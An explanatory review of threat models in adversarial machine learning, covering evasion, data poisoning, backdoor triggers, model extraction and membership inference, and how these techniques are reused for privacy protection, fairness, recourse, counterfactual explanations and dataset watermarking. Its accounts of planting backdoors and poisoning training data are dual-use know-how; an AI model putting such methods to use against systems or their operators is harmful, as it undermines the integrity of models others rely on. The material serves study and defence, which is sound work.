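# Threat models in adversarial machine learning when the goal is privacy, fairness or another aim beyond security

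## What does a threat model specify?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of what happens when someone deliberately changes the inputs, training data or queries of a learned model. It grew out of computer security. Spammers reworded their mail to get past filters, malware writers changed their programs to get past detectors, and researchers wanted to know how such systems fail and how to harden them. People now use the same techniques for other purposes. They alter photographs to defeat facial recognition, train classifiers to discriminate less, look for the change that would have got a rejected loan application approved, and probe a company's model for traces of data the company should not have used.

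A threat model specifies what an adversary wants, knows and can do, and who moves first. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vorobeychik, 2023) traces the field to spam, intrusion and malware detection, where the adversary is malicious and has anti-social aims, and many researchers still assume that attackers are bad. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the early attacks on spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that mislead neural networks, often by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. The field then grew quickly.

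### The parts of a threat model

The goal is what the attacker counts as success. An untargeted attack on a classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes) succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. Vassilev and colleagues sort goals more broadly into making a system useless to everyone, making particular predictions wrong, and learning something that the operator (the organisation that trains or runs the model) meant to keep confidential.

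The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows the model's design, parameters, training data and any defences. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers, and grey-box covers everything in between. Few outsiders have white-box access to a commercial system, but researchers assume it to test the worst case. The access they assume varies by subject. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) covers attacks on language-model systems that act through software tools. Of the 77 papers it covers that state the attacker's access, 51.9% assume black-box queries, 27.3% assume no access to the model, and 15.6% assume white-box access.

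Permitted actions are the things the attacker may change, and cost limits how much they may change. A malware author can rewrite almost any part of a program as long as it still runs. A poisoner may control 1% of the training records, with or without their labels. For images, researchers usually measure cost with a norm, a single number for the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, and $\ell_0$ is the number of values changed. Vorobeychik calls all of these highly stylised. Older security papers tended to use $\ell_1$ (the sum of the changes) or $\ell_2$, while computer-vision papers tended to use $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$. Vorobeychik attributes the difference more to research convention than to analysis of real threats.

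Finally, a threat model specifies the order of moves: whether the attacker acts before or after the operator finalizes the model, and whether the two interact again.

Some authors split the list more finely. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attackers who collude, lists seven entries, including the attacker's role and separate entries for knowledge of the model and knowledge of the data. A result means little without a threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots and other embodied systems, warns against comparing success rates across threat models, because the success rate of a hidden trigger planted during training and the loss of performance from a printed patch measure different risks. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that tests of ordinary failure, such as unusual weather, need an equally careful description of operating conditions, but that nobody should invent an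 attacker to supply it.

### Four kinds of attack

Evasion means changing an input to a finished model, but not the model itself, so that the output changes. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and making one doesn't require mathematics. US prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

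Poisoning means changing training data so that a model trained on it behaves differently. The attacker may want to ruin the model generally, change its answer on a few chosen cases, or plant a backdoor, a pattern that triggers a chosen answer whenever it appears. Around 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) reports a theoretical result by Kearns and colleagues that no learning algorithm can hold its error to $\epsilon$ if the adversary controls more than a fraction $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ of the data. Holding error to 10% therefore requires at least about 91% of the records to be sound.

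Model extraction means sending queries to a model and using the answers to build a copy. Attackers generally can't make an exact copy, but a functional imitation may be enough. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) distinguishes three measures of success: accuracy on the original task, fidelity (how often the copy agrees with the original, mistakes included) and transferability (whether attacks developed on the copy also succeed on the original).

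Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. Training lowers the model's error on the records it learns from, so one simple test guesses "member" when the error on a record is below the average for training examples. The answer alone can be harmful. If the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, membership reveals the diagnosis.

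Attackers who cannot inspect a model often build or borrow a substitute, called a surrogate. They compute a perturbation on the surrogate and then try it on the target. If it succeeds there, the perturbation is said to transfer. Transfer happens because models trained for the same task tend to learn overlapping decision boundaries.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured transfer with nine attacks and 181 image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary target models misclassified 6% of unaltered images. Perturbations computed on ordinary surrogates raised the average error to 77%. Against models hardened to resist such attacks, the same method raised the error only from 12% to 15%. With a moderately hardened surrogate, the error rose to 21%.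 Transfer therefore depends heavily on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. The surrogates and targets in this experiment were also built for the same public benchmark, which favours the attacker.

### The three basic formulas

Vorobeychik sets out the mathematics in three problems. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for a model with parameters $\theta$ and input $x$, $\delta$ for the perturbation, $c(\delta)$ for its cost, $\epsilon$ for the attacker's budget, and $l$ for the loss, a number that grows as a prediction moves away from a given label. Evasion is then

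$$\min_{\delta:\,c(\delta)\le\epsilon}\; l\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y_T\big).$$

A targeted attacker looks for the allowed change that brings the model's output closest to the target label $y_T$. An untargeted attacker instead pushes the output as far as possible from the true label.

Many tiny changes to an image can together be enough to fool a classifier. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.001 and the attacker may move each value by 4/255 of its range, moving them all in the directions that help shifts the total by about 2.4, though no single pixel changes noticeably. Neural networks are not linear, but Papernot and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to models extrapolating too linearly beyond their training data. The usual methods compute the gradient,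 which gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest, and use it to choose which way to move each value.

Robust training puts the attacker's problem inside the operator's:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\delta:\,c(\delta)\le\epsilon}\; l\big(f(x_i+\delta;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

For each training example $x_i$ with correct label $y_i$, the inner maximum is the worst loss that an allowed perturbation can cause. The outer minimum finds the parameters that minimize the sum of these losses. Operators approximate this with adversarial training, which alternates between computing perturbations against the current model and updating the model on the perturbed examples. Vorobeychik points out that the procedure doesn't require an assumption about where the perturbations come from, so they could follow a model of how human adversaries behave.

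Poisoning has two levels. The attacker turns a dataset $D$ into $D'$ and solves

$$\max_{D'}\; U\big(\theta(D')\big)-c(D,D')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(D')\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{d\in D'} l(d,\theta).$$

At the upper level, the attacker chooses the altered dataset that maximizes $U$, the resulting model's value to the attacker, minus the cost of the alterations. At the lower level, the operator trains on whatever data arrive and obtains the parameters that fit them best. Solving this problem exactly is very hard, because judging a single candidate change means working out what the model would have learned from it, so researchers simplify the learning problem or compute the poison on a surrogate. The lower level also includes the strong assumption that the operator trains as usual, without inspecting the data or changing the method in response.

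### What the attacker may change

The budget $\epsilon$ makes these problems tractable, but real attackers do not measure their changes with norms. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) proposed a taxonomy based on what an attacker needs to preserve, with five classes ranging from the tightest constraint to none.

| Class | Starting input | Requirement | Example |
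|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given to the attacker | No person can tell the result from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given to the attacker | The content survives; visible changes are fine | Pirated stream of a boxing match that must evade copyright matching |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | It looks like a real input to a person | Disguise worn past a camera while guards watch |
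| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries a certain content or payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found that well over fifty papers on defences, most of them motivated by security, used one set of rules: the attacker receives a random input and may change it only within a small norm. The closest class of real attack would be the indistinguishable perturbation, and the paper's main criticism is that it could find no convincing real case of one. A small norm is also a poor measure of what people notice, since shifting a whole picture by one pixel is a large change in any norm but almost invisible to a person. The defence papers' favourite example is a subtly altered stop sign that misleads a self-driving car,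 but an attacker who wants the car to miss the sign can knock it over.

Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small test on the best defence then available for handwritten digits, which had withstood every attack within the limits it was designed for. They ignored those limits and altered only background pixels, so each digit stayed legible, and the defended model got every image wrong. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused an error, after a median of six tries and without any knowledge of the model. Many defences also raised the error rate on unaltered data, which helps an attacker who submits ordinary inputs until one is misclassified. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with this last point. He argued that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them, and that a standard test set may not resemble real use anyway.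 The paper's criticism does not apply to research that studies small perturbations for reasons unrelated to security.

Later evidence mostly supports the critics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used optimisation. For network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients.

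Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculate when a hardened model is worthwhile. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model and $p$ the share of its predictions that face an attack. If all errors are equally harmful and the expense of training is ignored, a hardened model is worthwhile only if it loses less accuracy than $A \times p$. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of predictions face an attack, the hardened model's accuracy must stay above 94.05%. This calculation favors the hardened model, because it assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. A hardened model that falls below this threshold can still be worthwhile where an error caused by an attack does far more harm than other errors, as when a fraudulent borrower moves the money abroad.

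In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge the narrow problem of robustness to small perturbations still largely unsolved, and they find threat models harder to define for language models. "Harmful output" has no formal definition to serve as a goal, and attackers may type anything or even retrain the model, so their actions have no natural limit.

### Who moves first

Gilmer and colleagues argue that whoever moves second has the advantage. If the attacker must choose a method before seeing the defender's model, the inputs it produces will have a fixed statistical pattern, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the defender moves first, the model must withstand every pattern an attacker might later devise, including ones computed from the model's own parameters. Several proposed detectors of adversarial examples failed for this reason. They recognised existing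 attacks, but other researchers then designed new attacks that evaded them. In spam filtering, attackers and defenders take turns responding to each other.

Fenaux and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from knowing whether the defender has hardened the model. They compared a game in which both sides choose at once with a leader-follower game, in which the attacker learns the defender's choice first. The attacker did better with that knowledge in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points of error, and gained nothing in the other seven. The direction of the effect follows from the set-up, because a defender who cannot randomise can never gain by going first. Only the size of the effect is an empirical result, and it is small, though the attacker learned just one yes-or-no fact.

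### Privacy and fairness as aims

As early as 2016, Papernot and colleagues listed privacy and fairness among the goals of defence. Both goals need checkable definitions.

Privacy here means a limit on what others can infer about a person from data or from a model. Its best-known formal version, differential privacy, compares two runs of a computation, one with a given person's record and one without, and requires that the probability of any outcome differ between them by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. At $\epsilon = 1$ the factor is about 2.7. This $\epsilon$ is a privacy budget, unrelated to the attacker's. Differential privacy caps the success of membership inference but does not stop model extraction. Vassilev and colleagues also report negative results on using it to prevent attempts to infer facts about whole groups in the training data.

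Fairness measures compare a model's decisions across groups, and their definitions do not include an adversary. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) relates it to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Equal opportunity, from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) by Hardt, Price and Srebro, requires that the same share of deserving people in each group receive the favourable decision. Their stricter measure, equalized odds, also requires equal rates of mistaken approval. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) recommends equal opportunity where wrongful rejections are the main concern. Worst-group accuracy is the share of correct decisions in the group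 where that share is lowest.

An invented lender with 100 applicants from each of two groups shows how the measures come apart.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, approved | 40 | 16 |
| Applicants who would default | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, approved | 10 | 8 |
| Approval rate (demographic parity) | 50% | 24% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay (equal opportunity) | 80% | 80% |
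| Accuracy | 80% | 88% |

The lender satisfies equal opportunity exactly. It fails demographic parity because group B's approval rate is less than half of group A's, and it fails equalized odds because it approves 20% of would-be defaulters in group A but 10% in group B. Worst-group accuracy is 80%, in group A, even though that group gets more approvals. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 50 applicants from A and 20 from B, which would still violate demographic parity. To reach parity by raising group B's approvals to 50, the lender would have to accept at least 30 people who will default, limiting accuracy in group B to at most 70%.

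## Which security techniques are reused for other goals?

Most of the techniques in the previous section are also used for goals other than security, some with almost no change to the mathematics. Vorobeychik argues that three problems with no security motive are essentially the evasion problem. Strategic classification studies people who change their features, at a cost, to get a better decision, such as college applicants who pay for test preparation. Algorithmic recourse looks for a feasible change that would get a rejected person a favourable decision. A counterfactual explanation explains a decision by presenting the closest alternative input that would have changed it. All three involve finding a small $\delta$ that moves $f(x+\delta;\theta)$ to a chosen output.

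On this view, the problems differ mainly in the cost function $c(\delta)$. Security papers usually measure cost with a norm, while papers on strategic classification usually assume a linear cost, $c(\delta)=v^{\top}\delta$, where $v$ lists the cost per unit of change in each feature. Vorobeychik attributes the difference to mathematical convenience, because linear costs let researchers derive a closed-form classifier that withstands gaming.

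### One applicant, several answers

Suppose a lender approves a loan when 2 × income + savings − 10 is at least 0. An applicant with income 3 and savings 2 scores −2, so the lender rejects the application. What is the smallest change that would get this applicant approved?

By straight-line distance, the shortest route to approval follows the weights, $w=(2,1)$. A step of size $t$ in that direction adds $2t$ to income and $t$ to savings, which raises the score by $4t+t=5t$. The applicant is 2 short, so $t=0.4$ and the change is $(0.8,\,0.4)$. For any linear score with a shortfall of $m$, the same reasoning gives

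$$\delta=\frac{m}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w.$$

Other ways of measuring the change give other answers. One unit of income adds 2 to the score and one unit of savings adds 1, so the applicant makes the smallest total change by raising only income. If they can't change their income, they must make up the whole shortfall with savings.

| What is minimised | Change | New income and savings |
|---|---|---|
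| Straight-line distance ($\ell_2$) | Income +0.8, savings +0.4 | 3.8 and 2.4 |
| Total change ($\ell_1$) | Income +1 | 4 and 2 |
| Largest single change ($\ell_\infty$) | Income +0.67, savings +0.67 | 3.67 and 2.67 |
| Any of these, with income fixed | Savings +2 | 3 and 4 |

Differences in effort can have the same effect as a constraint. If a unit of income takes the applicant three times as much effort as a unit of savings, raising income by 1 takes 3 units of effort and raising savings by 2 takes only 2, so the applicant will choose to save, although nothing rules out earning more.

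These numbers can all be interpreted in several ways. A fraudster could use the first row for an evasion attack, writing 3.8 and 2.4 on the form when the true figures are 3 and 2. Someone gaming the rule could borrow 2 from a relative for the week of the application, which would raise their savings when the lender checks without making them more likely to repay. The lender could offer the last row as recourse by telling the applicant to save 2 more and reapply. The second row gives a short explanation of the decision, which is that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been 4.

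Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, show that this overlap extends to widely used algorithms. They compared a standard method for generating counterfactual explanations, proposed by Wachter and colleagues in 2017, with two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. For a linear score, all three can give the formula above. The explanation method minimises the squared gap to the target score plus a penalty on distance, and the penalty can leave its answer short of the boundary. With a penalty weight of 1, the applicant would get $(0.67,\,0.33)$ and a score of −0.33, which is still a rejection. As the weight shrinks towards zero, the answer approaches $(0.8,\,0.4)$. The proofs cover models that are linear, or nearly linear around the input, and the solutions are most alike for applicants who narrowly missed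 approval.

### What has to be reinterpreted

A successful targeted attack harms the operator because the target label $y_T$ is wrong. The target label of a counterfactual explanation can be right. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, treats the main formal difference as being that a model must misclassify an adversarial example but may classify a counterfactual correctly. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits that never makes a mistake has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals, since for a given picture of a 3 there is a closest picture of a 9.

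For the lender, whether $(3.8,\,2.4)$ is an attack depends on whether the person who submits those figures would repay, which is not part of the formula. Freiesleben's own loan example contrasts a higher salary and one fewer outstanding loan with two invented pets on the application form. Some papers, however, call an input adversarial whenever the model classifies it differently from the original, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

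The size of a change is also measured for a different reason. In an attack on an image, a small norm is meant to hide the change, whereas for a loan applicant the size of the change represents effort, and recourse the applicant couldn't see would be useless. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (Verma et al., 2020) concludes that counterfactual explanations and attacks solve a similar optimisation problem but require different properties of the solution. An explanation should alter few features, resemble realistic data and propose something a person can do, and research on attacks rarely considers the last two.

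Vorobeychik finds this unconvincing, because attacks that minimise total change also alter few features, and a malware author is likewise limited to changes that leave a working program. This is a fair point about the form of the constraints, but their content still has to be worked out for each application. For example, knowing which edits keep malware working does not help decide whether a nurse can raise her income by a third.

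Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard finding counterfactuals and finding adversarial examples as formally equivalent problems, and look for the difference in what the features mean. A person can understand "income +1" but can't make sense of a list of tiny changes to thousands of pixels. Freiesleben objects that researchers have produced usable counterfactuals for images and adversarial examples for tables of loan data, so the type of data cannot define either one.

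Success is also measured differently when an attack technique is reused to explain a decision. An attack succeeds once the label changes, even if the perturbation is larger than necessary. Attackers may even prefer perturbations that go well past the decision boundary, because these transfer better to other models. An explanation that changes more than necessary is misleading. If raising both income and savings by 1 would get a loan applicant approved, but the extra income would be enough on its own, a lender who gave both changes as the explanation would wrongly imply that savings had to rise. Freiesleben therefore requires a counterfactual to be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example only has to be close.

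### Where the shared mathematics stops

An untargeted attacker gains from any error, but loan applicants want approval whether or not it is correct, and those who would repay want the same outcome as the lender. A lender who trained against worst-case changes would also guard against changes that make good applicants look worse, which no applicant wants. Vorobeychik doubts that this matters much, since maximum error is only a stand-in for what real attackers want in security as well, and adversarial training works with perturbations from any source.

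In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) measured how much an adversary's incentives matter for image classifiers. They treat the usual worst-case adversary, who gains from every wrong label, as a special case and compare it with adversaries who gain from only some. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, an ordinary classifier labelled 93.1% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 79.8% for one trained against the worst-case adversary. They also trained classifiers against an adversary who gains from only one wrong label per class. When they had assumed the correct adversary, accuracy against it was on average at least 6 percentage points higher than with worst-case training.

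A wrong guess about the opponent's goal lowers a classifier's accuracy. In one test, Ehrenberg and colleagues assumed an opponent who gains only when animals are labelled as vehicles or vehicles as animals. Against the worst opponent of that kind, their classifier was 73.4% accurate, compared with 67.4% for one trained against every error. Against an opponent who gains from any error, their classifier's accuracy fell to 33.4%, compared with 45.5% for the other. Vorobeychik's point about the algorithm still holds, since the researchers changed only how the adversarial training loop generates perturbations. But the choice of goal makes a real difference to accuracy, so the operator has to justify it.

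A more basic limit is that the evasion formula treats each input separately, so it doesn't account for competition over scarce loans. If the lender has money for only 50 loans and ranks applicants by score, a score of 0 doesn't guarantee a loan, because the change one applicant needs depends on how much the others change. Vorobeychik models this as a game among the applicants, but researchers have studied it very little.

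Strategic regression is a non-security counterpart to data poisoning. People supply the values from which a model learns, and they may misreport them because each wants the model to be accurate in their own case. A simple remedy is to fit the model by minimising the sum of absolute errors, since no group can then gain by misreporting together. Research on strategic regression assumes that anyone might misreport, whereas research on poisoning considers corrupted shares of the data from tiny to very large. Vorobeychik suggests borrowing from the poisoning research, since it seems likely that only a few people misreport in practice.

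### Techniques and their second uses

Some techniques carry over with a new user and purpose and little new mathematics.

| Technique | Security use | Other use |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Get malware or a disguised face past a detector | Alter a photo before posting it so that face recognition fails |
| Universal perturbation | Make a model misclassify most images with a single pattern | Protect many photos from AI editing with a single pattern |
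| Poisoning | Ruin or steer a model through its training data | Release photos from which unauthorised models learn little of use |
| Hidden training-data signals | Plant a backdoor that a trigger activates | Mark a dataset or model so that its owner can recognise later use |
| Extraction | Copy a model through its answers | Build a stand-in for a closed model so that outsiders can study it |
| Membership inference | Find out whether a person's record was in the training data | Look for evidence that a model trained on data without permission |
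| Adversarial training | Harden a model against evasion | Train a model so that an opponent cannot infer group membership from its output |

With universal perturbations, nobody has to compute a new pattern for each image. Vassilev and colleagues report in the NIST taxonomy that these patterns also work across different network designs. This is as useful to a photographer who doesn't know which model will process a picture as it is to an attacker.

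Hiding signals in models or data is perhaps the most direct reuse of a security technique. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, 2024) describes how a company can plant a backdoor in its own model as a watermark. If a suspected copy gives the prearranged answer whenever the trigger appears, the company has evidence that the copy came from its model. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) cites a similar method for dataset owners, called Radioactive Data, which makes small changes to images before release so that models trained on them carry a statistical trace.

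An owner who released the images unmarked can use dataset inference, which is related to membership inference but tests whether a model's answers reflect a whole collection rather than a single record. The result is a probability, and later changes to the model can weaken it. A positive result doesn't by itself prove misuse, because two datasets may resemble each other or share images that circulate widely on the web.

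Evasion can also test a system's reliability when there is no opponent. Carlini and colleagues note that random testing is poor at finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. Searching for the worst input can find such a failure, and a system that withstands a determined search is unlikely to fail by accident. They still require a threat model for this use, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

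### A template for protective uses

Zhang and colleagues gather the protective uses of attacks on images into one template. They follow a portrait photo after its owner posts it online. A recognition service may identify the face, a company may collect the photo for training, and a generative model may put the person into scenes that never happened. Bots that collect photos may first have to pass a test meant for humans. Later, the owner may need to prove where a copy came from. For each of these moments, researchers have developed a protection that relies on how sensitive learned models are to small, carefully constructed signals. In general form, the owner replaces the image $x$ with an altered version $\tilde{x}=T(x)$ such that

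$$\underbrace{d(x,\tilde{x})\le\epsilon}_{\text{utility}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{F\big(g(\tilde{x})\big)\ne y}_{\text{protection}}.$$

The utility condition limits the distance $d$ between the two versions, so that people can view and share the picture as before. In the protection condition, $F$ is the unwanted system and $y$ is the output it is designed to produce. The function $g$ represents anything the system's operator does to the picture before running the system on it, such as compressing it, resizing it or trying to remove the perturbation. Protection succeeds if the system still fails on the processed picture.

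The meanings of $F$ and $y$ depend on the use. For a face cloak, a perturbation that hides a person from face recognition, $F$ is the recognition service and $y$ is the correct identity. For images meant to resist training, $F$ includes the training and $y$ is a model that works well on ordinary pictures, so the problem has two levels, as in poisoning. Proof of origin reverses the second condition. A designated verifier $V$ must still find the owner's mark after processing, which Zhang and colleagues write as $V(g(\tilde{x}))=1$.

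The main addition to the evasion formula is $g$. Al-Maliki and colleagues leave it out, saying that outside safety and security, the threat model for socially useful attacks doesn't assume that defenders exist. Zhang and colleagues make the safer assumption that the operator can keep changing its processing, while the owner has to commit to a perturbation before release and can't revise the copies already in circulation. Most protections have so far faced only fixed or weakly adapting opponents.

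### Why black-box access is the harder test for a protector

Security evaluators assume white-box access because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse. This practice follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the system works except for a small secret, such as a key, that the defender can easily replace.

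The lender can reason in the same way. A change with a straight-line length of 0.8 raises the score by at most $0.8\times\sqrt{5}\approx 1.79$, but the applicant needs an increase of 2. With that budget, even someone who knows both weights can't get this applicant approved, so someone who has to guess them can't either.

Now suppose the applicant doesn't know the lender's rule and works from a surrogate that approves when income + 2 × savings − 9 is at least 0. The surrogate also gives a score of −2, and the smallest change that gets its approval is $(0.4,\,0.8)$. On the lender's real rule, this change raises the score by only 1.6, to −0.4, so the lender still rejects the application. A change one quarter larger, $(0.5,\,1)$, would be just enough, but the applicant can't learn that from the surrogate.

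Someone who wants to protect a photo is in the applicant's position, because the perturbation has to work against a service that its designer usually can't inspect. Success against a known model shows only that this one model fails. Zhang and colleagues therefore reverse the usual scale. Their transferability axis starts with white-box evidence as the least demanding, followed by grey-box evidence, where the surrogate and the target share a component such as a publicly available base model. Black-box evidence is the most demanding, because protection depends entirely on transfer from surrogates. White-box tests remain useful for ruling methods out, since a perturbation that fails against a model its designer knows completely is unlikely to work against an unknown one.

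The evidence on this axis is uneven. The survey classifies 37 of 43 methods for hiding faces from recognition as black-box, but only 8 of 34 methods for preventing AI editing and imitation. Even a black-box success shows only that a method works on the services tested. Fenaux and colleagues found with hardened models that transfer can fall sharply when the target differs from the surrogate. The security literature offers limited help because, according to Al-Maliki and colleagues, white-box studies dominate it and only about 60 of 6,000 papers on adversarial examples used realistic settings. Much of what protectors reuse has therefore been shown to work only in white-box tests, which are easier to pass than black-box ones.

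### Why the fields developed separately

Counterfactual explanations, adversarial examples and strategic classification have different origins. Freiesleben traces counterfactual explanations to philosophical work on statements of the form "if S had been the case, Q would have been the case", psychological research on how people explain things to each other, and European data protection law. Adversarial examples come from the study of software reliability. Strategic classification is about incentives, a subject in economics.

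The fields also worked with different data. Research on explanations mostly used tables with a few meaningful columns, such as income and savings, while research on attacks mostly used images. Ehrenberg and colleagues describe most work on strategic classification as theoretical and limited to linear classifiers. A researcher studying a loan rule with two inputs has little reason to read about how to measure changes to an image's pixels, even if both problems reduce to the same formula.

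Zhang and colleagues find that the five communities behind the protective uses published in different venues and used incompatible vocabularies, threat models and criteria for success, even though they all worked on images. As a result, readers can't easily compare a success rate for a face cloak with one for an image that resists training.

Vorobeychik illustrates the gap between strategic classification and security research with a 2021 paper by Levanon and Rosenfeld on making strategic classification practical. The paper does not mention adversarial training, the standard tool for a closely related problem. He also sees little influence of strategic classification on security research. The gap has since narrowed a little. *Adversaries With Incentives*, which Rosenfeld co-wrote, adapts adversarial training to strategic opponents.

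## Who counts as the attacker and who as the defender?

In security writing, "attacker" usually means someone who alters data or sends queries to change or probe another party's model, and who is also assumed to be in the wrong. Both parts of that definition fit the man who wore wigs to get fake licences past a face check. Only the first part clearly fits a photographer who alters pictures of a demonstration so that the police can't identify the people in them. Yet both people try to make face recognition fail by changing its input, and the same evasion formula describes both attempts.

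The terms "technical attacker" and "technical defender" assign no blame. The technical attacker is the party that changes data or queries to alter or probe a model's behaviour, and the technical defender is the party whose model is the target. These roles don't determine whose interests deserve protection, which is a question of rights, harm and law. The affected person, whose data the model uses or whose case it decides, may have neither role. In the protest example, the photographer is the technical attacker and the police are the technical defender, while the demonstrators, who have the most to lose, may not know that anyone has altered the pictures.

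### Different names for the same parties

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, who study photos altered to defeat facial recognition, follow security terminology and call the privacy-seeking user the attacker. In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues reverse the roles, calling the owner of an image the "protector" and the operator of the unwanted system the "adversary". They point out that treating perturbations as a threat assumes something about who adds them and why.

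Both conventions have drawbacks. The security usage lets readers apply results on evasion and poisoning directly, but "attacker" sounds like an accusation when the person only wants to share holiday photos. The reversed usage makes the purpose clear but changes the meaning of familiar terms. In security, an adaptive attacker studies a defence and designs inputs to get past it, whereas for Zhang and colleagues an adaptive adversary is an operator that studies the altered images and changes its own processing. Readers of both literatures can easily attribute a result to the wrong side. "Owner" can also refer to the wrong person, since a photographer may own a picture whose publication endangers someone else.

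*Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (Jia and Gong, 2019) describes three parties. The user publishes some data, such as page likes. The attacker trains a classifier to infer something private from that data, such as political views, and could be a social network, an advertiser or a data broker like Cambridge Analytica. The defender adds noise to the data before the attacker sees it, and could be a browser extension. These labels reverse the usual technical roles, because the "defender" perturbs the data and the "attacker" runs the model.

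Distinguishing the user from the defender is useful because the defender may fail to protect the user. Jia and Gong criticise some earlier defences for needing direct access to users' private attributes, since a single breach of the defender would then expose every user's attributes. Their own system, AttriGuard, does not need the true attribute.

Agnew, McKee and colleagues (2023) instead use the term "technologies of resistance" for tools meant to restore control to people subject to data collection and automated decisions. The term fits a protester facing the police better than it fits a film studio, but a studio could use the same perturbations to keep its pictures out of a small company's training data.

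### What researchers assume about attackers

Impact statements from NeurIPS 2020 offer some evidence of how common it is to assume that attackers are bad. That year NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, required authors to describe the broader impact of their work, both good and bad. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) used these statements in *Adversarial for Good* to study the values of researchers in the field. They searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for strings such as "adversar", "robust" and "poison", which left 154, then selected by hand the 91 that dealt with an adversary who interferes with a model. Of these, 88 had an impact statement.

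The four authors read most of the 16 "spotlight" papers, which reviewers had rated highly, and drew up questions from the themes they noticed. All four then coded each spotlight paper independently, and two of them, chosen at random, coded each of the other 75. They discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. They dropped a question about whether a statement treated technology as neutral, because they couldn't judge this reliably.

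| Assumption | Statements that made it | Statements that did not | Could not be coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness is good in itself | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Attackers are bad and defenders are good | 38 | 8 | 42 |

Many of the 88 statements were perfunctory, and 58 mainly restated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work. Forty-five mentioned some negative impact. The most common was a security concern, in 23 statements, usually that adversaries might use a published attack. Thirteen mentioned other harms to society, and only five considered the ethics of conducting the research. Of the 91 papers, 60 had non-military government funding, 32 had military funding and 28 had industry funding.

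Albert, Delano and colleagues conclude that most adversarial machine-learning researchers at NeurIPS hold both assumptions. The counts are 62 of 88 statements (70%) for the first assumption but only 38 of 88 (43%) for the second. The second count becomes a majority (83%) if the 42 statements that could not be coded are left out, but researchers who were silent on the point may have had no view or seen no reason to give one.

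Even the 70% has another possible explanation. The 36 statements that gave a specific use mostly mentioned self-driving cars or health care, where almost everyone wants robust models. Someone who writes that robustness is good while thinking of a car may not have considered surveillance cameras. That would still be an oversight, which is much of what the study alleges, but it would be easier to correct than a firm belief.

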